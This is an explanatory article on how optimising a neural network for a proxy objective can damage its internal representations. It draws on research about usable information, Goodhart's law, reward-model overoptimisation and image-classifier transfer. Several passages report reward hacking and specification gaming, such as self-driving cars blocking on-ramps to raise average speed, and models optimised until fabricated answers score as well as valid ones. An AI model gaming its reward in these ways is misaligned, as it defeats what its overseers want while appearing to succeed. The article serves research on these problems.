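# Task training and damaged representations: what a model loses when it is optimised for a proxy

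## What a representation is, and what it means to damage one

In machine learning, a representation is the internal activity that a neural network computes from an input and uses to produce its output. Before an image classifier produces the word "ostrich", it turns the photograph into a long list of numbers, which is its representation of the photograph. Training shapes those numbers to serve one measurable task, but people often want them for a wider purpose, such as a starting point for other tasks, a model of what happens in a brain or how some part of the world works, or something an engineer can read. If the training rewards only the task, a network can keep getting better at it while its representation gets worse for the wider purpose. However, plenty of task training makes a representation better for other uses too.

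### From input to output

A network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The output of any layer is a representation of the input, and the individual numbers in it are called features. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes in a picture as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers. Its later layers reduce these to 2,048 numbers, and a final layer turns the 2,048 into a probability for each of 1,000 labels. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call the part of a network that computes the representation the encoder, and the part that turns it into a prediction the task head, or head. Where to divide the two is a choice, since every layer produces a representation.

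The loss is the number that training reduces. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label, averaged over the training examples. A probability of 0.9 on the right label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which small change to each weight in the encoder and the head would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training affects the last layer most directly, because the head is a linear classifier and the numbers it receives have to fall on different sides of flat boundaries. Any order that appears in earlier layers is a by-product. Zhang and Bottou (2023)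 argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that nothing in optimisation favours accumulating features that do not improve performance on the training task.

Many networks are trained in more than one stage. Pretraining is the first and longest, usually on a large general dataset; language models are pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on a new and usually narrower dataset or reward. Transfer means using a representation learned on one task for another, either by freezing the encoder and training a new head or by fine-tuning the whole network. Researchers often use the KL divergence to measure how far a trained model has moved from its starting point. They give both models the same input, divide the new model's probability for each possible output by the old model's, and average the logarithm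 of that ratio, weighting each output by its probability under the new model. The result is zero when the models' output probabilities are identical. The KL divergence compares only outputs, so two models with zero divergence may still differ internally.

Data that resemble a network's training data are in-distribution, while data that differ systematically from them, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, are out-of-distribution.

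### The proxy and the fuller standard

The proxy objective is the measurable task or score that a model trains on as a stand-in for something wider. The fidelity objective is the fuller standard that people also want the representation to meet, such as letting someone reconstruct the input from it, matching brain recordings, or supporting tasks the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose a mapmaker draws a map only for drivers and revises each edition according to how quickly test drivers reach their destinations. Roads and junctions get clearer with each edition, but the mapmaker removes contour lines and small streams because they clutter the page. Later, a hydrologist uses the map to try to work out where rain will run. The mapmaker had scored each edition on arrival time, the proxy objective, and never on how accurately it showed the terrain, which is the hydrologist's fidelity objective.

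Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. The mapmaker gamed nothing, because the drivers really do arrive sooner; the score just left the terrain out. (How hard one can push on a proxy before the true objective starts to fall is the subject of the theory of overoptimisation.)

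### Deleted, unusable, unused

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations. It identifies four questions they ask about an internal state: whether it carries some information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the rest of the system uses it. Usefulness depends on the goal, which is a matter for the fidelity objective. Each of the other three questions corresponds to a way a representation can go wrong.

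A property is **deleted** when inputs that differ in it produce the same internal activity, as height is missing from a map without contours. No later computation on the representation can recover it. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports something close to this in small networks trained on a task from neuroscience. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, whose sides swap at random. The correct answer is the direction, left or right, of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. The network needs the colour to find the direction but can then drop the colour. In the last layer of the trained network, a separate decoder recovered the full one bit of information about direction and almost nothing about colour.

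**Unusable.** The information is still there, but a simple reader cannot get it out. (A reader here is any predictor that takes the representation as its input, such as a new head.) On the map, the heights might survive as a column of coded figures in the margin. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In the classical theory of information these tell you a great deal about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anyone with less, they are close to worthless. Their theory measures what a limited reader can extract. Let V be the set of predictors the reader may use, Z the representation and Y the property of interest. The usable information is then

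I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z),

where the first term is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach without seeing Z, and the second is the lowest it can reach with Z. If Y is a fair coin flip, guessing without Z costs one bit. A reader that gets the cost down to 0.2 bits has 0.8 bits of usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives the classical quantity, mutual information. With a smaller V the answer can change completely. Take a representation of two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, where Y is whether their signs agree. A small nonlinear network reads Y off perfectly, but no linear reader beats chance.

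V is usually the set of linear predictors, and the usual instrument is the linear probe, a linear predictor trained to recover some property from the activity of one layer while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio introduced the name and trained probes on ResNet-50 to predict each image's label. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong for 99% of validation images. The error fell almost continuously from layer to layer and reached 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels lack, so the whole improvement comes from a change in format. Training can therefore make information more usable as well as less usable, and ordinary classifier training makes information about the labels it rewards more usable.

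In practice, whether information counts as deleted or unusable depends on how hard one looks for it. Kleinman and colleagues' decoder was a small neural network, and its result of zero means only that this decoder found nothing. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that strict deletion hardly ever happens in a standard decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models. Two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, both at initialisation and after any finite amount of training. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions, and their algorithm rebuilt the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. The theorem assumes smooth components, and deliberate choices such as rounding the weights can make it fail. Still, when a language model seems to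 have lost something about its prompt, it is more likely that the information has become hard to read or that the model does not act on it.

A representation is **unused** when the information is present and a probe of modest power can extract it, but the model's output does not depend on it. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave models that answer questions about images pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. One model, with 3 billion parameters, answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In about half the cases where it gave the familiar number instead, small nonlinear probes assigned the true count more than 50% probability at some middle layer. For a larger model in the same family, the figure was 62.5%. In these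 cases the correct count was present in the middle layers, but the expected count outweighed it in the later ones.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models on 83 images, chosen because one of the models barely reacted to changes in them. Linear probes on each model's vision component distinguished altered from unaltered images with 72 to 79% accuracy (chance is 50%), yet the models' answers rarely changed.

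A probe alone cannot establish that a model uses what the probe finds; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that a layer may hold leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream ever touches. One has to intervene. The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how much the model's performance on its main task changes. (Probes have other limits, and so does this method.)

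The right repair depends on whether the information is unused, unusable or deleted. If it is unused, a new head may be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that image classifiers that rely on backgrounds have often learned the object's features too, and that retraining only the last layer gets the classifier to use them. Unusable information requires a more expressive head or more processing, while deleted information requires a different encoder or the original input.

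### Why the task score does not show it

The score depends only on the network's outputs for the examples chosen for scoring. If a property makes no difference to the right answers on those examples, a network that has deleted, scrambled or ignored it can score as well as one that has kept it intact. Damage to something the task does need shows up only if the test contains cases where it matters. For example, a benchmark that shows only two-legged ostriches cannot reveal that a model never counts legs. Zhou and colleagues gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks until the outlines of objects were gone. On one of them, RePOPE, about half of a model's answers never changed, and more than 90% of those unchanged answers were correct.

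Almudévar and Ortega define two representations as equivalent for a task if neither holds information about the answer that the other lacks. Equivalent representations can still discard different information about the input. They are guaranteed to contain the same information about it only when the task is to reconstruct the input.

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier whose layers can all be run backwards, so that it discards nothing about the picture until the final step before the labels. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, its error was 24.7%, the same as that of an ordinary ResNet, which has no such guarantee. The reversible network needed about seven times as many parameters to match the ResNet, and a version of roughly ordinary size did somewhat worse, at 26.7%. Still, nobody could tell from the matching scores which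 network had kept all the information about the picture.

The score can also be misleading. Zhang and Bottou trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on it for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

| | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (trained task) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (transfer) |
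|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| With weight decay | 94.9% | 29.2% |

Anyone choosing between the two by performance on the trained task would have picked the one that transfers far worse. Swapping the datasets produced the same pattern, but the transfer gap shrank to three points (78.9% against 75.9%).

### When lost information counts as damage

A representation can discard information without being damaged. A classifier that has to recognise a face at noon and at dusk should ignore the lighting. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant to finding the way through, but relevant to finding a place to climb out. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) states the general rule that the quality of a representation is relative to a task.

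Keeping more information doesn't always help either. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) studies worlds small enough to count every case. One such world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to report the left-hand digit. A representation that sorts the states into {00, 01} and {10, 11} keeps one bit about the world and always determines the answer. One that sorts them into {00, 10}, {01} and {11} keeps one and a half bits but leaves the answer to a guess half the time. In 57 of 243 comparisons of this sort, the representation with more information about the world had the same amount or less about the answer. Kleinman and colleagues found that surplus information went with worse performance in trained networks too. The longer they first trained a network to report the checkerboard's colour, the more colour information it retained afterwards and the worse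 it did on new examples of the direction task.

A representation is damaged only relative to a stated fidelity objective. Without one, any classifier that ignores irrelevant detail, such as shadows, would count as damaged. A testable claim of damage specifies which property should have survived, which decoder should be able to recover it (or which behaviour should depend on it), and on what data. It also needs a comparison, such as the same network before fine-tuning or one trained with a different loss, because if no network of that kind ever represented the property, its absence is poor evidence that training destroyed anything.

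## Goodhart's law, specification gaming and the cost of an incomplete objective

In a simple example, an input consists of two independent numbers, a and b, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 4 respectively. An encoder compresses the input into a single number, a weighted sum of a and b, which is the only input to the linear decoders. The proxy objective is to report a, and the fidelity objective is to reconstruct both a and b. Average squared error measures success at each.

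The best code for the proxy is a alone. It gives zero proxy error but carries no information about b, so a decoder can do no better than guess b's mean. The average squared error of that guess is b's variance, 4, so the code has lost four fifths of the input's variance.

The obvious repair is to add the reconstruction error to the training loss, multiplied by some weight L.

| The code keeps | Proxy error | Reconstruction error | Total loss |
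|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | 4L |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 + L |

With L at 0.2, the total loss is 0.8 if the code keeps a and 1.2 if it keeps b, so training still drops b. A code that mixes a and b has a total loss between the losses for keeping only a and keeping only b, so it never beats the better of the two. Those two losses are equal when L is 1/3. Below that, the code loses b entirely, so a small penalty for lost detail can have no effect on what the code keeps. Above it, the code keeps b and loses a, and the proxy error jumps from 0 to 1.

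Now give the code room for two numbers. With L at zero, the loss is the same whether the second number carries b or nothing, so something other than the task decides. Random starting weights usually let some of b through, and once the head ignores it, the task no longer pushes it out. Weight decay does, slowly, and so does any charge for the size of the code. Without such pressure, any L above zero is enough to save b. (Weight decay was also what hurt transfer in Zhang and Bottou's CIFAR experiment.)

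Codecs for machine vision, which compress images for software to analyse, are a real counterpart. Their training loss penalises every bit, so capacity is deliberately limited. In *Towards Task-Compatible Compressible Representations*, de Andrade and Bajić (2024) trained an encoder to support depth estimation in street scenes, froze it, and gave its code to a second codec that had to label every pixel as road, car and so on. The second codec needed almost as many bits with the depth code as without it. They then retrained the first encoder with a small reward for reconstructing the picture, and the total number of bits needed for the labelling task fell by 26.2% at equal quality. They measured this on the training images and suspect some overfitting. When the second task was to reconstruct the picture, the saving was 22.2% on street scenes and 10.3% on a more general set of photographs.

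The reward also cut the bits needed for depth estimation itself by 74.8%. Adding a second term to a loss cannot lower the best achievable value of the first, so the encoder trained without the reward must have either failed to reach its optimum or generalised poorly. De Andrade and Bajić interpret the original failure as a loss of usable information. In their view, the encoder and its decoder had adapted to each other, and other decoders could not easily use the encoder's output.

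### What happens to the attributes an objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the two-feature result. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, and people are better off when any of them rises. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a minimum, and raising any attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources.

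The theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose it converged with some omitted attribute still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy score would rise, so the optimisation could not have converged.

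Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose each has a minimum of zero, revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

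| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a unit of resource spent on revenue adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity, so optimising the incomplete proxy raises utility. At 5 each, that advantage is gone, and any further shift from diversity to revenue lowers utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the proxy includes the attributes that people currently gain most from per unit of resource, and the machine wastes nothing, then raising the proxy raises utility for some distance around the starting point.

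The paper notes that convergence to the minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute, with a few technical conditions, are sufficient. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm. To avoid this loss, the paper proposes either holding the omitted attributes fixed or letting people revise the proxy as the world changes.

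*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes milder damage. An AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine, this system also gives some weight to the true objective, so the unevaluated dimensions get less effort than they should but need not fall to the minimum. For example, if there are two equally valuable dimensions, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the system weighs the evaluation and the true objective equally, the evaluated dimension gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%, and total quality falls by about 5%.

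In Wang and Huang's model, the true objective is a weighted sum of dimensions, so a single score that weighted every dimension correctly would cause no distortion. Distortion comes from dimensions that the score omits or misweighs. Their further claim that a single overall score leaves nearly every dimension uncontrolled therefore doesn't follow from the model.

A proxy can fail just by weighing attributes wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that respond to every attribute people care about but trade them off at different rates than people would. Optimising such a proxy still leads to a state where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, but it may be the wrong state. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction sacrifices satisfaction completely.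 Similarly, training the two-feature code with L at 0.2 discards b even though the loss counts errors in both features.

Other theorems in the paper concern proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets two switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one of the four outcomes, yet an agent that optimises it hard enough crashes the trains. With continuous states, Cross and colleagues show that a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test of agreement, because a proxy can pass if its error is a narrow enough spike of false value at the worst state. They do not show how often training would produce such a proxy, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict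 test to be well aligned.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in relation to British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms now called Goodhart's law.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. If the goal and noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 3 and 1 respectively, an option that scores 4 above average is on average only 3 above average on the goal. A higher score still means a better outcome on average. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, so a higher score can mean a worse outcome. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page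 and worse after that. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades but the pupils learn nothing more. The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, breeders raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true score rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a reward model, a network trained to imitate human ratings. Because human ratings are expensive, the study replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It used the gold model's judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised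 a language model against each proxy.

They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The true score, measured from the original model's average, followed

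best-of-n: R(d) = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(A − B log d)

where A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. A sets how fast the true score rises at first, and B how soon the decline sets in. For best-of-n, with A = 1 and B = 0.1, the true score peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 10. These values are only illustrative, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples for each prompt. The researchers chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. It predicted the new results well.

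Larger proxies had a smaller B, so the true score peaked higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning, a common precaution, helped no more than stopping early, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant, because the optimised answers became less and less like the ones the proxy had learned from. They also classify the omission of relevant features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, as extremal.

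How much optimisation a proxy can bear depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true score that grows as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the original model brings no guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimisation. Data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. With noiseless labels from a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the square-root form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the best true score. With noisy labels it explained about 95 to 96%, and for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted about as well in every condition. The experiments therefore support slow, roughly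 logarithmic growth more firmly than the square root. The formula also describes the best score available and leaves out the fall beyond it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the fall in true reward geometrically. It represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Any reward is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it earns. If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction differ by less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's direction from inside the solid improves both. Eventually the path hits a face and must turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy reward, but it may lower the true reward.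 The path turns again at each further face, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

Karwowski and colleagues use an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward to calculate when to stop training, before any reward within that angle could fall. In their experiments, stopping there prevented every decline but gave up between 10 and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

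When reward hacking begins depends partly on how it is defined. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use the term when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy at the expense of the true objective. The stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before optimisation, which excludes proxies that never tracked the true reward. The optimised policy must then earn less true reward than the reference policy. On the curve with A = 1 and B = 0.1, everything beyond d = 5 is overoptimisation, but it counts as reward hacking in this stricter sense only beyond d = 10, where the model is worse than it was before optimisation.

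### Whether the theory carries over to representations

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns states of the world. We can apply it to a representation by treating the attributes as features of the input, the resource as the capacity of the code and the proxy as the training task. The proof then works only if dropping a feature frees capacity and the freed capacity can be used to reduce the proxy error. Both conditions hold for the code with one number, but neither has to hold for the code with two. Once that code stores *a* exactly, the proxy error is zero and extra capacity cannot reduce it.

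Large networks may be closer to the second case. The reversible classifier i-RevNet is evidence that a network can recognise a thousand kinds of object without deleting the rest of the picture. However, a classifier trained on cross-entropy never reaches zero loss, so it can always improve a little more on the task. Narrow layers, added noise, weight decay and a penalty on the amount of information kept also limit capacity. A claim that task training deleted something is stronger if it identifies which of these was responsible.

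Specification gaming also differs from damage to a representation in where it shows. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of self-driving cars rewarded for average speed as a stand-in for smooth traffic. The cars may learn to block the on-ramps so that those already on the motorway go faster. Anyone watching the road can see that something is wrong. The two-feature encoder does exactly what its designers asked, on every input, and there is no misbehaviour to see. Its loss comes to light only when somebody asks for b. (A test for b has the same weakness as any other measure if someone then trains the network to pass it.)

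The survey by Wang and colleagues explains reward hacking by compression in the score rather than in the model's representations. An evaluator that looks only at final answers may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, although the model may represent the difference. Training on such a score does not reward the model for acting on that difference, so the information goes unused. It is deleted only if some further pressure favours a more compact representation.

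Representations can also improve before they get worse. An encoder with random weights is a poor starting point for most tasks, and training it on one of them usually helps with several others before it hurts any. Showing whether the network has passed its peak for the wider range of tasks therefore requires measurements at several points during training, not just one at the end.

### The case that imperfect proxies are usually benign

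Every useful proxy is imperfect, but optimising one usually does some good. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments, and the true reward fell at some point in only 19.3% of them. They made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, so this figure is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. A carefully designed proxy should do better than a random blend, but real optimisers also search far larger spaces of behaviour.

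Sceptics can also reject the main assumption behind the impossibility theorems, that a machine can vary each attribute separately, subject only to a shared limit on resources. Actions usually change many attributes together. For example, it is hard to improve a road's surface for lorries without also improving it for buses. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on evaluated dimensions also benefits unevaluated ones that correlate with them, but hold that some distortion remains unless the correlation is perfect. The objection is also weaker for more capable optimisers, which find more ways to separate attributes that normally go together, so a proxy that is safe with a weak optimiser may not be safe with a strong one.

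A proxy that leads to very bad behaviour may still need correcting at only a few points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a flawed, hand-written reward and learn a correction from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, concentrating on places where the original reward was too high. On a set of benchmarks built to provoke reward hacking, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

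We can test the argument from correlation for representations on the two-feature code. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9 instead of zero, and the code keeps only a, a decoder can estimate b as 1.8 times a, which reduces the reconstruction error from 4 to 0.76. On data like the training data, most of b can therefore be recovered even though training did not reward keeping it. If the correlation disappears in new data while both variances stay the same, the decoder still estimates b as 1.8 times a, and its error rises to 7.24, which is worse than guessing the mean every time.

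## Image classifiers that gain accuracy and lose detail

Changing the training loss can make an image classifier slightly more accurate but its representation much less useful for other tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The researchers compared nine losses and trained eight networks with each. They then froze every network and replaced its head with a new linear one, trained on the network's 2,048 features, for each of eight other datasets. These were the two CIFAR datasets and six others of food, birds, flowers, pets, cars and scenes.

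The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, in which the head gives each label a score and the softmax function turns the scores into the probabilities that the loss uses. The other eight losses differ from it in various ways. Label smoothing sets the target for the right label slightly below certainty. Dropout sets random features to zero during training. Two losses add a penalty, one on large scores and the other on large weights in the head. Logit normalisation rescales the scores to a fixed overall size. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Cosine softmax scores a label only by the angle between the image's features and that label's weights. Squared error penalises the right label's score for differing from a fixed target and every other score for differing from zero.

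| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Pets, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 92.0% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 92.9% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 92.5% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 92.6% | 54.7% | 91.2% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 92.0% | 45.4% | 91.2% |
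| Penalty on head weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 92.4% | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Penalty on scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 92.3% | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 91.1% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

All the alternatives except squared error beat ordinary softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. But softmax's frozen features were the best, or tied for best, on seven of the eight other datasets. Cosine softmax scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary softmax on ImageNet but 23.6 points lower on Stanford Cars, where the task is to name a car's make and model. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern with a second network design and with chest X-rays.

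### Class separation

The table's third column measures how tightly a network groups the images of each class. Cosine distance is zero for two feature vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. The class separation index is

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two images).

In the softmax networks, two images of the same class were on average 65% as far apart as two images picked at random. With squared error the figure was about 16%. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

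Tight groups help the task because the head can separate classes only with flat boundaries. Suppose two classes have their means at −1 and +1 along some direction, with the boundary at zero and a normal spread of 0.5 around each mean. About 2.3% of images fall on the wrong side. If training cuts the spread by a third, the error drops to about 0.1%. But the spread within a class consists of real differences between images. In the class "sports car", these include the shape of the headlights and the slope of the roof. The loss does not reward keeping such details, though a later user may need them to tell one car model from another.

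The model loses nothing if the new task uses the old classes. Of the 37 breeds in the Pets dataset, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and a little extra class separation improved transfer to Pets. Kornblith and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet head from scratch on 40,000 images, and the softmax features did worst in that test. The researchers describe the more separated representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images.

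The temperature in cosine softmax helps show the mechanism. The loss divides each cosine by the temperature before converting it into a probability. Suppose an image's features have a cosine of 0.5 with the right label's weights and zero with those of the other 999 labels. At a temperature of 0.01, the right label already has a probability of almost 1, so training barely moves the features any further. At 0.08, its probability is only 34%, so training keeps pulling every image of the class towards the same direction.

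| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% |

As the temperature rises to about 0.04, the network gains accuracy on ImageNet but loses detail. Above that, it loses another 19 points on Cars with no further gain on ImageNet. Networks can also become more accurate without losing detail. Kornblith and colleagues found that augmenting the training images raised accuracy with little change in class separation.

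### Where the damage sits

When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on each new dataset, the differences between loss functions almost disappeared. On Cars, the 45-point gap between softmax and squared error shrank to 0.1 points and reversed direction. Accuracy averaged over the eight datasets ranged only from 85.1 to 86.4%. On the scene dataset SUN397, however, cosine softmax still trailed ordinary softmax by 6.5 points.

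The likely explanation is that the choice of loss mainly changes the last few layers, which a comparison of the networks' internal activity also suggests. In the final layer of features, 92.8% of values were above zero in the softmax networks, compared with fewer than 25% in those trained with cosine softmax or squared error. Fine-tuning changes these late layers a great deal. The earlier layers evidently still contained the information a car classifier needs, and training on new labels was enough to rebuild the later ones.

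Fine-tuning lets the network learn from the pixels again, so this result does not show that the final features contained the missing detail in some hidden form. In practice, people who can retrain the network for each task lose little, so almost all of the loss falls on those who rely on frozen features because they have few labelled examples or must serve many tasks with one encoder.

### Neural collapse and merged labels

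In the extreme case, every image of a class has the same representation and the index reaches 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that classifiers approach this state when training continues well past the point of zero training error, and they called it neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

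1. The features of all images in a class gather at the class mean.
2. The class means spread out as evenly as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron.
3. The head's weights for each label line up with that class's mean.
4. The network in effect gives each image the label of the nearest class mean.

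Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, work out what complete collapse would do to a finer task. A network might be trained only to tell animals from objects, using ten equally common kinds of picture, five of animals and five of objects. If collapse is complete, the network maps every new picture to one of two points, so a head trained later on the ten original labels receives only two different inputs. It can assign only one label to each point, and that label is right for at most one picture in five, so no amount of data can raise its accuracy above 20%.

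That would be deletion in the strict sense, but Hui and colleagues found that new images never collapsed completely in real networks, even where the training images did. Partial collapse was still associated with worse transfer. When they fine-tuned networks saved at several stages of training on two merged classes, the more collapsed networks ended up less accurate on the finer labels. Collapse deepens as training goes on, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of training time. The results do suggest that some damage can survive fine-tuning, at least in small experiments like these, which used 500 new examples for handwritten digits and 10,000 for photographs. The researchers also saw weaker signs of collapse in the earlier layers of a small network.

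The small variation left after apparent collapse can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its features formed five tight clusters. Complete collapse would have capped accuracy on the original ten classes at 50%, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues found these with an automatic clustering method, trained a linear head on the resulting groups, and reached 93% on new images, about the same as when the network trains on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

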